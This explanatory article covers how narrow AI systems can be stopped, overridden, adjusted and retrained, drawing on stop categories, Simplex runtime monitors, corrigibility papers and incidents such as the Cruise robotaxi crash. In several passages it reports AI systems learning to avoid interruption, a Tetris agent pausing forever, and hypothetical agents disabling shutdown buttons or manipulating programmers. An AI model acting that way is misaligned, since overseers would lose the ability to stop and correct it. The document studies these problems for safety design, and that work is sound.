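# How narrow AI systems stay open to human intervention, and what system design has to do with it

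## Narrow AI and the demands people make of it

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one kind of task or works in one limited domain, such as playing chess, labeling photographs, suggesting films or steering cars. The people who run such systems expect to be able to switch them off, correct their mistakes, change their settings and put them to new uses, and usually they can. Engineers, lawyers and AI safety researchers have studied how far they can do so and why, under various names.

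A warehouse robot that carries goods from the shelves to the packing tables, for example, has wheels, a lifting platform, cameras and a computer that picks its route. A worker can stop it by pressing a red button on its side. A dispatcher can send it to a different aisle, a technician can lower its top speed, and the manufacturer can load new software overnight.

### What makes a system narrow

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define narrow AI in their vocabulary for the field, *Information technology* (2022), as a system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem". They define general AI as a system that handles a broad range of tasks to a satisfactory level. Neither definition specifies how many tasks make a range broad, so in practice narrowness is a matter of degree.

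A chess engine sits near the narrow end. It works on a board of 64 squares under fixed rules, and its only output is a move. An image classifier also has a single kind of output, a label such as "cracked" or "intact", but the photographs people give it can contain anything. A recommender, which ranks films or products for each user, has to handle changing tastes, and its own suggestions influence the clicks from which it later learns. A driving system has one job, but that job includes recognising pedestrians, predicting where they will walk and choosing a path among them, on roads where no designer can list every situation in advance. A warehouse robot resembles a driving system but works in an easier setting, since its owner can map the building and mark out the lanes. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes software and explains tax law is much broader than any of these.

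A narrow AI system can be capable and can work without close supervision. A carrying robot may drive around all night with nobody watching. People would ordinarily call it autonomous, but ISO/IEC reserve that word for a system that can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The robot cannot decide to take up other work, so by this definition it is only automated. ISO/IEC call the opposite of autonomy heteronomy, which means operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight.

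### Policy, objective, training and deployment

The robot's policy is the rule that determines, at each moment, whether it drives on, turns, lifts or waits. A policy takes the situation as input and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Programmers can write one by hand ("if an obstacle is within one metre, brake") or have a computer learn one, in which case nobody writes the rule down in readable form.

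Learning needs a measure of success, and this measure is the objective. In reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward after each step, the objective is the total reward that the system can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Training adjusts the policy to make this sum as large as possible. Other narrow systems have other objectives. An image classifier's training rewards correct labels, while many chess engines pursue their objective during the game, by searching possible moves for the one with the best prospects.

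Much of the need for outside correction arises because an AI system's objective only approximates what people want, sometimes poorly. One learning program, set to play Tetris, avoided losing by pausing the game forever. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, cites this case as a reason designers have to revise their reward functions.

Training is the phase in which data or experience shape the policy, and deployment puts the system to work. In the ISO/IEC life cycle, a system goes through inception, design and development, and verification and validation before deployment and operation. Many systems stop learning before they are deployed, so their policies stay fixed during operation. The ISO/IEC term for training that continues during operation is "continuous learning". The difference matters for human intervention because only a policy that is still learning can change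 in response to how supervisors treat the system.

### Two conditions of openness

A system is open to external demands if people can stop, redirect or change it from outside and its behaviour does not work against them. The phrase is not a settled technical term. The two conditions can be called access and non-resistance. Non-resistance depends on what the system does, while access depends on buttons, passwords, time and information, and on somebody being there to use them.

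People can have access to a system that still resists their intervention, and the standard example is a warehouse robot. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong, then at Google DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute respectively, imagined a robot that can either sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1, which is higher because carrying matters more to the owner. Without intervention, the robot learns to work outside. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work is then at most 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so a robot that learns from its rewards comes to stay indoors.

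The shutdown button works perfectly throughout, but the robot now avoids the place where people press it and no longer does the work the owner valued most. It can learn this from the averages alone, without any concept of a button. The people in the example meant to protect the robot on wet days, not to change its task, but the robot's learning treats their intervention as a feature of the task. This is a problem even though one could object that staying out of the rain is sensible and hardly counts as working against anybody. The example uses invented numbers, so it shows that people can have access to a shutdown button while the system still resists its use, but not how often this happens in real warehouses. The more serious concern in the paper is a system that learns to disable the button.

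The opposite case, in which a system doesn't resist intervention but people have no way to intervene, is more common. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory affairs, sorts medical devices by how much control they leave to the user. Under direct control, the device performs a task and then waits for a person to act. Under supervisory control, it senses, decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In the remaining class, the device also acts by itself, but the user cannot intervene in time. Such a device need not resist its user, because it acts too quickly or offers no way to step in. Similarly, if a warehouse robot loses its radio link in a distant aisle and its red button is out of everyone's reach, nobody can intervene until somebody walks over.

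A lack of information can keep people from intervening in a system, just as a lack of time can. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener pictured a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing prevented him from switching the factory off, but he did not know that he needed to.

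Both conditions also come in degrees, and they can hold for one person or one kind of change and fail for another. The firm that leases the warehouse robot can stop it at any time but may have to rely on the manufacturer to change its software.

### Which demands count

The simplest demands are commands like "stop," "wait" or "go to aisle seven." People also make corrections, telling the system or its maintainers that it did something wrong, such as leaving a pallet in front of a fire door. They can also change settings, for instance by lowering the speed limit on the packing floor, to alter how the robot does its usual work.

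If a dispatcher tells the carrying robot to fold shirts, nothing happens because the robot lacks the ability, which is different from resisting the demand. Engineers can rebuild or retrain it to fold shirts, and it counts as open to the new task as long as nothing in its behaviour obstructs them. Openness to new tasks in narrow systems therefore depends heavily on engineers' access to the hardware and code, whereas a chatbot can often take up a new task from a one-sentence description.

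Legal requirements reach a system indirectly. A rule that robots must slow down near people binds the firm that runs the warehouse, and somebody there has to turn it into a speed setting or a code change. Some requirements concern openness to human intervention itself. Thomas Herrmann, a researcher on human-centred technology at Ruhr University Bochum, argues that people must be able to veto AI decisions. He also reports, in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), that EU guidelines do not ask for human intervention in every decision cycle, which may be neither possible nor desirable.

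Critch and Krueger divide this list into instruction and control. Instruction is the human ability to convey to a system what it should do, as the dispatcher does by messaging the robot. Control, which the red button provides, is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when the normal means of understanding and instructing the system are not working well, for example by shutting it down, repairing it or taking it apart. Critch and Krueger admit that pulling the plug could also be described as an instruction, with the laws of physics as its interpreter, but they treat it as a special case because it can override whatever arrives by keyboard or voice.

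Orseau and Armstrong note that the aim is to allow interruption only in the ways a system's designers specify, not to let anyone interrupt it at any time. A warehouse robot can ignore a visitor's shouted order and still be open to human intervention. Designers must separately decide whose orders take priority.

### Controllability, interruptibility, intervenability, corrigibility

Four established words cover parts of this ground, and writers do not always keep them apart.

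Engineers use the term controllability, which mostly concerns access. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes a controller (an authorised person or another external agent) who acts on a system through control points. A control point can be a switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The specification places external control on a spectrum from none to direct control. It also covers the handover of control from one agent to another, including the time and other resources this takes. An engineer applying the specification to the robot would ask where the control points are, who may use them, and how long a person needs to take over.

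The concept of interruptibility comes from reinforcement learning. Orseau and Armstrong call a policy interruptible if, on a given signal, a different rule can take over the system's actions, such as "stop all movement" or "back away from the edge". Safe interruptibility also requires the system to learn to behave as though it will never be interrupted again, however often people have interrupted it. Any bias from interruptions must fade with time. The robot that stays indoors is interruptible, but not safely interruptible. The requirement rules out systems that learn to seek interruptions as well as those that learn to avoid them.

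Herrmann's intervenability, a concept from the study of how people work with machines, requires an interface that lets users observe an automated process, change its course for a limited time or a single case, and then return control to the system. In one of his examples, from the warehouse trade, an AI component orders stock automatically, and a clerk holds back a single order until a storm has passed, after which the system resumes. Herrmann distinguishes this from the emergency stop, which shuts the process down completely, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. He uses the word "intervention" only for temporary changes like the clerk's. In its wider and more common sense, the word covers any human act that changes what a running system does or will do, including stops and reconfigurations.

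Corrigibility comes from AI safety research and concerns what the system itself does when people try to correct it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, presented it as a new problem area in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement of a paper that appeared at a workshop the following January. In that paper, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out at least four things that a corrigible system must do:

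- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- refrain from manipulating or deceiving them;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

Later definitions of corrigibility are shorter. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Nayebi (2026) paraphrases the original idea as staying amenable to correction, shutdown or modification.

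The 2015 list requires more than non-resistance. If the cable behind the red button snaps and a robot carries on as before, it hasn't resisted anyone, but it fails to meet the third item. A cheap circuit that tests the cable every second and lights a warning lamp would meet that item, though nobody would credit the circuit with a cooperative disposition. With narrow systems, it is often impossible to tell whether good behaviour under correction comes from a disposition or just from the wiring, and the difference may not matter.

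### A remark from 2015

Soares and colleagues begin their paper by observing that the AI systems of their day were correctable, in the sense that after discovering a bug "one can simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily". They contrast these systems with the paper's subject, hypothetical machines at or above human general intelligence, which might act to prevent correction. The paper does not survey or test existing systems. Five years later, Critch and Krueger similarly observed that owners could safely shut down or destroy nearly all the machines of the time if they wished. The exception was machines without an owner, such as the internet.

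The remark is a fair description of ordinary software in 2015, but it depends on several assumptions. Somebody has to discover the bug, which Wiener's bottle manufacturer failed to do in time. That person, or someone they can reach, also needs the authority and the technical means to stop the system before it does harm, and to alter it.

Soares and colleagues write that programming a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button is straightforward. In their view, problems begin only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. The rainy warehouse example complicates this, because the robot considers no such option and human intervention still shifts its behaviour away from what its owner wanted. The two papers are compatible if the first is about deliberate obstruction and the second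 about a side effect of learning. In that case, a narrow system that people can stop and modify may still behave in ways that work against them.

This leaves three questions about narrow systems. Does their openness to human intervention come from the narrowness of the task, the way engineers build and train the system, or the people and procedures around it? How reliable is that openness when the system keeps learning, when events move fast, or when the operator is tired or badly informed? And how useful is it, given that someone who can stop a robot can also stop it at the wrong moment?

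## Stopping, overriding, adjusting and retraining

People who want a running system to behave differently can stop, override, adjust or reconfigure it. These interventions differ in what they change, how long the change lasts and what the person has to know.

A stop halts the system until someone restarts it or a preset time passes, without changing its policy or settings. The person stopping it has to notice that something is wrong and know where the button is, but doesn't need to know what the system should have done instead. With some machines, the person also has to know whether halting is safe.

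An override replaces the action the system chose with another one. For example, a dispatcher who sees a spill in an aisle might steer a warehouse robot around it by remote control. The override lasts for one decision, or until the person hands back control, and does not change the system's policy or settings. The dispatcher has to know a better route than the robot's and have the time and skill to drive the robot along it.

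An adjustment is a temporary change to the data, thresholds or rules that a system works with. The dispatcher might mark aisle four as closed until noon, when the normal map returns. The robots still choose their own routes, so nobody has to steer them, but the dispatcher has to foresee how they will respond to the altered map. For example, they might all crowd into aisle five.

A reconfiguration changes the system through new settings, new code or retraining, and the change affects every later case and every user until somebody changes the system again. The person making the change must know which part of the system is at fault and what else depends on it. If the fault lies in a learned policy, there is no readable rule to correct, so engineers change the training data or the objective, train again and test the result. Engineers can often reconfigure a system without taking it out of use.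 *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people and authorities halt dangerous technology, describes a US recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and all the cars stayed on the road.

An adjustment can become a reconfiguration if people forget to undo it. If the map does not revert automatically and nobody reopens aisle four, the robots will avoid it indefinitely.

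### Six levels of effort

Herrmann uses the word "intervention" only for temporary changes, which he classifies in a taxonomy. He separates AI that controls a process continuously, such as a self-driving car or a smart home, from AI that decides case by case, such as software that handles insurance claims or reorders stock. For both, he ranks interventions on six levels of mental effort, based on how much a person has to plan and then correct the plan in response to feedback. He takes this idea from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people pursue goals.

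| Level | Continuous control | Case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the process for a set time or until the situation changes | Reject a decision until new information arrives or a deadline passes |
| 2 | Take over detailed control for a while | Reject or change the decision in the present case |
| 3 | Temporarily change data, thresholds or rules | Change data, thresholds or rules for the present case |
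| 4 | Change parameters or rules to find out what happens | Do the same with the present case |
| 5 | Change parameters or rules for a period in the future | Change them for certain types of future case |
| 6 | Influence processes while allowing for side effects on others | Influence several interdependent cases while allowing for side effects |

Automatic parking illustrates the lower levels. If preschoolers approach, the driver pauses the car until they have passed (level 1). If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree, she can take over and park it herself (level 2), or instruct the system to change direction further from the obstacle this one time (level 3). She could also stand in front of the tree so the sensors register an obstacle sooner.

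In the warehouse, the clerk works at level 1 when holding back an order until a storm has passed, at level 2 when changing the quantity of one order, and at level 3 when setting a rule that certain goods no longer get priority delivery. At level 5, the clerk delays a whole class of orders until a supplier has updated its warranties. At level 6, the clerk puts an order on hold until a court has ruled, knowing that other deliveries depend on it.

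The pump example falls between continuous control and case-by-case decisions, since software monitors the pump all the time but somebody handles each warning as a separate case. Suppose the software warns that fluctuating pressure means the pump needs replacing. The plant operator, who has a spare ready, ignores the warning to see whether the pump fails (level 1). She could also raise the threshold at which fluctuations trigger a warning (level 3), then check old records to see whether the higher threshold would have suppressed warnings that proved correct (level 4).

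Level 1 is therefore a temporary stop and level 2 an override, while the higher levels are mostly adjustments. Herrmann derived the levels by analysis and did not test them. Even in his own examples, the boundaries between levels are unclear. He puts the command "slow down" at level 2 but slowing down through a scenic landscape at level 3. The ranking also leaves out time pressure. Taking the wheel in a narrow street may well be more taxing than reducing a garden's watering for the coming days, although Herrmann puts the watering at level 5. Testing the levels would be difficult, as he acknowledges, because nobody has yet built the complete interface he proposes, and because interventions respond to exceptional problems that experimenters cannot easily reproduce. For now, the taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for designers than as a measure of effort.

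How much a person needs to know about the system is also debatable. Herrmann thinks that even a driver who can simply take the wheel should know why her car is heading for the tree. It may have no sensor for such ground, misread what its sensors record, or have a dirty camera. His demand seems too strong for a single override, since she can avoid the tree without a diagnosis, but she does need one to choose a useful adjustment or tell the manufacturer what to change.

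### Why the change should expire

Herrmann wants interventions to end by themselves because people forget to end them. Some trucks have an assistant that brakes automatically to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the highway close in front of the truck, the assistant may brake against the driver's wishes, so some drivers switch it off in such situations. Occasionally they fail to switch it back on, which raises the risk of an accident. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it is on.

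An emergency stop, by contrast, may require an awkward restart, so people tend to avoid it and let a faulty process run, or find an unofficial way around it. The temporary button gives them an easier option. But the assistant might come back on while cars are still merging, and Herrmann expects managers to check whether the interval is too long or too short.

Herrmann also separates intervention from reconfiguration, using an office coffee machine as an example. Turning a knob adds water to one cup, and the next person gets the usual strength. If the knob changed the setting permanently, one person's taste would alter everybody's coffee. But if almost everyone turns the knob, somebody should change the preset amount. Herrmann applies the same reasoning to software that wrongly suspects almost everyone with dual citizenship of social fraud. Clerks could reject its results one at a time, but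 an error this regular calls for a change to the system itself. Noticing the pattern requires a record of past interventions. Engineers can also use that record as training data, with effects that depend on how the system learns.

### Safe states and stop categories

A halted system is in a safe state if it causes no further harm. A chess engine is in a safe state however it is halted, but a machine with weight, heat or momentum can do damage long after someone has switched it off.

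Perez recounts a railway disaster in which a parked train stayed still only because a locomotive kept running. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters cut its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. This left no running locomotive to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train, which had stood still for hours, rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

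The way a machine comes to a halt matters as well. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, part of a robot maker's documentation, sets out briefly:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes the power.
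- Category 2 also brings it to rest in a controlled way, but the power stays on.

Cutting the power to stop a robot can be dangerous because it gives up control over the movement. According to *Glossaries*, an appendix to a robot manual, a robot arm in a category 0 stop may leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as possible. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path. A warehouse robot carrying a tall stack of boxes might need a category 1 stop, since abrupt braking could throw the load onto the person who pressed the stop button.

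Category 2 allows a quick restart. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, it is unsuitable for shutting a machine down when there is danger, and operators should use it only when changing the operating mode. This is probably because a machine with live motors can start moving again. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, tells designers to choose a category based on a risk assessment and what the machine has to do. All three categories specify how a machine stops, but they don't guarantee that it stops in a good place.

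### Escalators, process plants and railways

Perez uses an escalator, a process plant and a railway to explain why some stops are harder than others. The escalator is the simple case, because anyone nearby can see the danger and pressing the stop button is generally safe. People can still fail to press it. In February 2026 a man got caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Needless stops are also risky, because an abrupt halt can injure riders, so escalators slow down gradually for ordinary halts.

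Stopping a process plant can itself cause an accident. A refinery holds material that is hot, pressurized or reacting, and closing a valve at the wrong moment can start a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Sensors and automatic valves do the same if a measurement crosses a threshold, and a common design also moves the plant towards a safe state if it loses power. Operators still have to interpret the instruments. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms indicated high pressure, but staff attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. A release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers.

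A train that stops safely can still endanger the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and lay small explosive charges on the rail. The next train set them off as it ran over them, and the noise warned its driver to stop. Radio, telephones and electrical track circuits have since taken over most of this work, but stops still require coordination. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform so that people can get out safely.

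Perez regards the plant and the railway as difficult in different ways and does not rank them. He adds a fourth type for AI agents that carry out complex tasks through other software and may resist being stopped. Even without resistance, narrow AI can be hard to stop. Software that controls a chemical reactor needs a shutdown sequence, and a warehouse robot that halts in an aisle blocks the robots behind it. In both cases the difficulty comes from the physical process and what it is connected to, however narrow the AI's task.

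### Hard cases

When a driverless car has to stop on a motorway, its driving software must keep working until the car is in a safe state, so halting all the system's activity at once would be the wrong way to stop it. At 30 metres per second, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, and it is then stationary in a lane where other cars are still travelling at 30 metres per second. To reach the hard shoulder, it has to keep steering and monitoring the traffic. A machine in a category 1 stop similarly keeps its power until it is at rest.

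A fault may remove the abilities a system needs to stop safely. According to a technical analysis in a filing by the robotaxi operator Cruise (2024) with California's utilities regulator, how its cars stopped depended on the severity of the fault. A car with degraded performance would pull over to the side of the road. After a partial loss of its main driving functions, it would slow down gradually and steer out of high-risk areas such as intersections. After a total loss of those functions, it would stop quickly in its lane, the least desirable place to stop.

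One of these cars caused harm while stopping in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which braked too late, struck her at about 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped about 1.78 seconds after the impact. At about 1.83 seconds it began moving again with the woman underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour before its final stop.

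The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for the company, traced the second movement to a wrong classification. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the laser sensors that the collision software relied on, and the software registered the frontal hit as a side impact. Registering it as frontal would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place. The car never identified the person under it and finally halted because its wheels were turning unevenly.

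*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the same investigation to criticise the stopping strategy itself. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. No movement was safe with a person trapped under the car, though the roadside may be the best place for a car with a failing sensor. Remote staff connected to the car only after it had begun to pull over, so they had no chance to override the manoeuvre. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for them after any collision, even if it blocks traffic. He also advises readers to assume that the investigation, which the company commissioned and partly redacted, presents the company as favourably as possible. But its account of the second movement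 is damaging to the company, which makes that part easier to believe.

The crash shows that stopping a system also requires keeping it halted until a person or a sound rule releases it. The car came to a standstill, but its software treated that position as a point on the way to somewhere else.

On October 3 Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until a quick fix improved the detection of pedestrians underneath a car or outside the area very close to it. According to Cruise, its chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles. Stopping a fleet can give engineers time to reconfigure it, but the people who must decide to stop it also bear the cost.

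A classifier has no moving parts, but its outputs can still cause harm after it is switched off. Suppose that software flags benefit claims as fraudulent and an office stops the payments automatically. Switching the classifier off on Tuesday does not help the families who lost their payments on Monday. Perez observes that a halt does not undo what a system has already done and may leave scheduled tasks and sent instructions behind. An override works only between the output and its execution. Herrmann wants a human decision-maker to be able to review an AI-generated stock order in that interval, because once the goods are on a truck, the clerk can only send them back. Once benefit payments have stopped, the office has to find every affected family, reconsider each decision and pay the arrears. A classifier is therefore in a safe state only when nobody is still acting on its wrong outputs,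 and the office can ensure this only if it has kept a record of them.

The last case is a model whose training data must be withdrawn, for instance because a company used people's photographs without permission. Deleting the photographs doesn't change the trained model, because they have already shaped its policy. Stopping the model prevents further use but doesn't delete it, and adjusting it to block certain outputs hides the photographs' influence without removing it. The dependable remedies are to train a new model without the disputed photographs or to delete the old one. Perez counts the deletion of unlawfully built models among the stops that authorities can order, and cites a 2021 order by the US Federal Trade Commission against the company Everalbum. Deletion is an unusual stop because nothing remains to restart. A business that rents the model can usually only stop using it, since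 retraining requires the original data and deletion has to reach every copy.

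## Where human commands enter a system and who has priority

A warehouse robot's learned policy is usually one component of a larger machine, and people control most of the rest. The policy takes input from cameras and a map, and outputs a speed and a direction. Hand-written software checks these values and passes them to the motor controllers, and the motors draw power from a battery through a switch. People can intervene at any of these parts, and at several of them the intervention works however the policy behaves. This arrangement is much of the reason narrow systems stay open to human intervention.

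Suppose a rack in aisle four is leaning and the dispatcher wants to keep the robots out. Her command can enter the system at four points: the power, network and access rights; a layer between the policy and the motors; the inputs, thresholds and rules; and the learned parameters, which are the numbers inside the policy that training adjusted.

### Four entry points

The bluntest option is to cut power to any robot near aisle four. The dispatcher can also disconnect a robot from the network that sends it orders, or withdraw its access rights, such as its permission to open the door to that part of the building. None of these measures depends on the policy, because its output has no effect without power or permission. A switch cuts the power within a fraction of a second, although a moving robot takes longer to stop. Withdrawn access rights take effect when the door or other equipment next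 checks them, which may be immediately or only after a login expires.

Cutting the network stops a robot only if its designers made it halt when it loses the signal. Otherwise it carries on with its last order. If the fleet software still lists the delivery as open, it may also send another robot into the aisle. Perez warns that stopping an AI agent at one point may likewise leave its activity running elsewhere. Access rights can also be too coarse to carry out a command precisely. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Those models are far from narrow, but a dispatcher would face the same difficulty if she needed to stop one robot and her software could only block the whole fleet.

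A layer between the policy and the motors allows finer interventions, because it can replace one action and leave the others alone. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a formal model of this. They write π(a | s) for the probability that a policy π gives to action a in situation s, and add a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the system actually carries out that action. For a layer that forbids certain actions, the function is

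P(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if a is allowed, and 0 if it is not

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed actions. At the entrance to aisle four, the policy might give 70 percent to driving in, 20 percent to turning left and 10 percent to turning right. If the dispatcher forbids driving in, Z is 0.3, so the robot turns left with a probability of 0.2/0.3, or about 67 percent, and right with a probability of about 33 percent. Remote control is the extreme case, in which the operator's command has a probability of 1 whatever the policy puts out.

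Such a layer can act within one control cycle, which in a robot may last a few hundredths of a second. It does not depend on a well-behaved policy, but it needs accurate information about where the aisle begins. If the policy gives no probability to any allowed action, Z is zero and the formula is undefined, so designers must provide a default action such as braking. A policy that trains with the layer in place may learn to get around it, depending on the algorithm, while one whose training is over usually has no incentive to do so.

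The dispatcher can also change the policy's inputs by marking aisle four as closed on the map. This works only if the policy responds to a closed aisle as its designers expect, and its training may have included few closed aisles. How reliable a setting is depends on where it enters the system. A speed limit in the motor controllers holds regardless of the policy's output, but a speed limit given to the policy as an input holds only if the policy has learned to stay within it. A new input takes effect when the software next reads it, so a robot that plans its whole route in advance may finish the old route first. A faulty sensor can also change the inputs and redirect a machine as effectively as a dispatcher can.

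Changing the learned parameters means retraining the policy, for instance on pictures of damaged racks. This is the slowest route and depends entirely on the learned part, and the new policy may be worse at something the old one did well. But none of the quicker measures would teach the robots to keep away from a leaning rack that nobody has reported. A sensible dispatcher would therefore block the aisle at once, mark it as closed for the day, and ask the manufacturer about retraining afterwards.

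### From command to standstill

Even a command that enters at the right point takes time to work. Suppose a robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and 0.3 seconds pass between the stop command and the start of braking, because the signal has to cross a radio link and the brakes have to engage. The robot then slows down by 1.5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres

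where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. The robot covers more than a third of this distance before it has begun to slow down. The calculation leaves out the time that a person needs to notice the danger and reach the button, and during each second of that the robot travels another 1.5 metres.

At 3 metres per second, the same robot would need 3.9 metres to stop, 0.9 during the delay and 3 while braking. That is more than three times as far. At 0.75 metres per second, it would need only about 0.4 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a low speed limit can shorten the stopping distance more than a faster radio link can. Even with no link delay, the robot would still need 0.75 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second.

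### A monitor with a simple fallback

Engineers often build the layer between policy and motors as a runtime monitor with a simple fallback controller, a design known as the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three components. A high-performance controller does the normal work, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A simple, safe controller can handle potentially dangerous situations. A monitor switches control of the machine between them. Engineers originally used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in engineering and operations, traces the pattern to a 2001 paper by Sha and cites later work on flight control and spacecraft.

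In current research, the high-performance controller is often a learned one. The condition for switching away from it is stricter than "switch when the machine is in danger", because by then it may be too late. A robot one metre from a wall has not hit anything, but at 1.5 metres per second it can no longer avoid doing so. Call a state recoverable if the fallback controller, starting from there, can keep the machine safe from then on. The monitor should leave the learned controller in charge only if

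Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

where x is the present state, T is the time until the monitor's next check, Reach(x, T) is the set of all states in which the machine could be during that time, and R is the set of recoverable states. If any of the reachable states lies outside R, the monitor switches to the fallback.

For a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and a fallback that simply brakes, the condition reduces to a distance. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 0.15 metres before the next check and then needs 1.2 metres to stop, so the monitor must trigger the brakes as soon as an obstacle is within 1.35 metres. For machines that move in more complicated ways, engineers have to compute the reachable states while the machine runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes such real-time analysis as a concrete basis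 for switching.

The same paper stresses that the fallback does not have to do the learned controller's job. A braking routine cannot deliver boxes, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify, so they can know that the robot will brake without verifying the learned policy. A stop button can also trigger the fallback, so that the person pressing it does not have to know how to bring the machine to rest. This is one way to meet the EU AI Act's requirement, which Perez quotes, that a stop button or similar procedure must allow a high-risk system "to come to a halt in a safe state".

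The drawback is that the monitor may intervene too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system can allow its high-performance controller only as much freedom as the proof for its fallback permits. If engineers can prove recovery only from a small set of states, the monitor has to switch to the fallback whenever the machine leaves that set, even if the fallback could have recovered from farther out. Jäger and colleagues therefore give their mobile robots several fallback controllers and compute the safe region for the current context during operation. The robots stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitating examples was steering, though such tests cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought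 to introduce.

Instead of switching, a system can use a safety filter, which computes a corrected action at every step. Jäger and colleagues note that these filters can cause chattering, where commands flip rapidly back and forth.

A monitor is also limited by what it can detect. If a learned vision system overlooks a pallet and the monitor relies on the same system, the monitor will also treat the aisle as clear. A second copy of the software doesn't help, because it has the same flaw. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the architecture to perception as well as control, and recommends backups that use different algorithms or different sensors. *GURU* draws the same concern from the nuclear industry, where the main worry is software faults shared by all identical copies.

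A machine can stay safe from moment to moment while its task becomes impossible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing monitors mostly check for hazards such as collisions and leaving the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its budget. Without this check, a warehouse robot that avoids every obstacle by taking long detours could run out of battery in a distant aisle before finishing its task.

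### Who has the last word

When a person and a machine issue different commands, the outcome often depends on which acts closest to the motors. Designers therefore set priority when they choose where to connect a joystick. An operator can drive the robot into a wall if the joystick signal enters after the runtime monitor, but if it enters before the monitor, the robot brakes at 1.35 metres no matter who is steering.

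Systems usually let a stop command override any command to move, whoever gives it, and require a separate, deliberate action to restart. For other conflicts, designers can give priority to the human, the machine, or either one depending on the situation.

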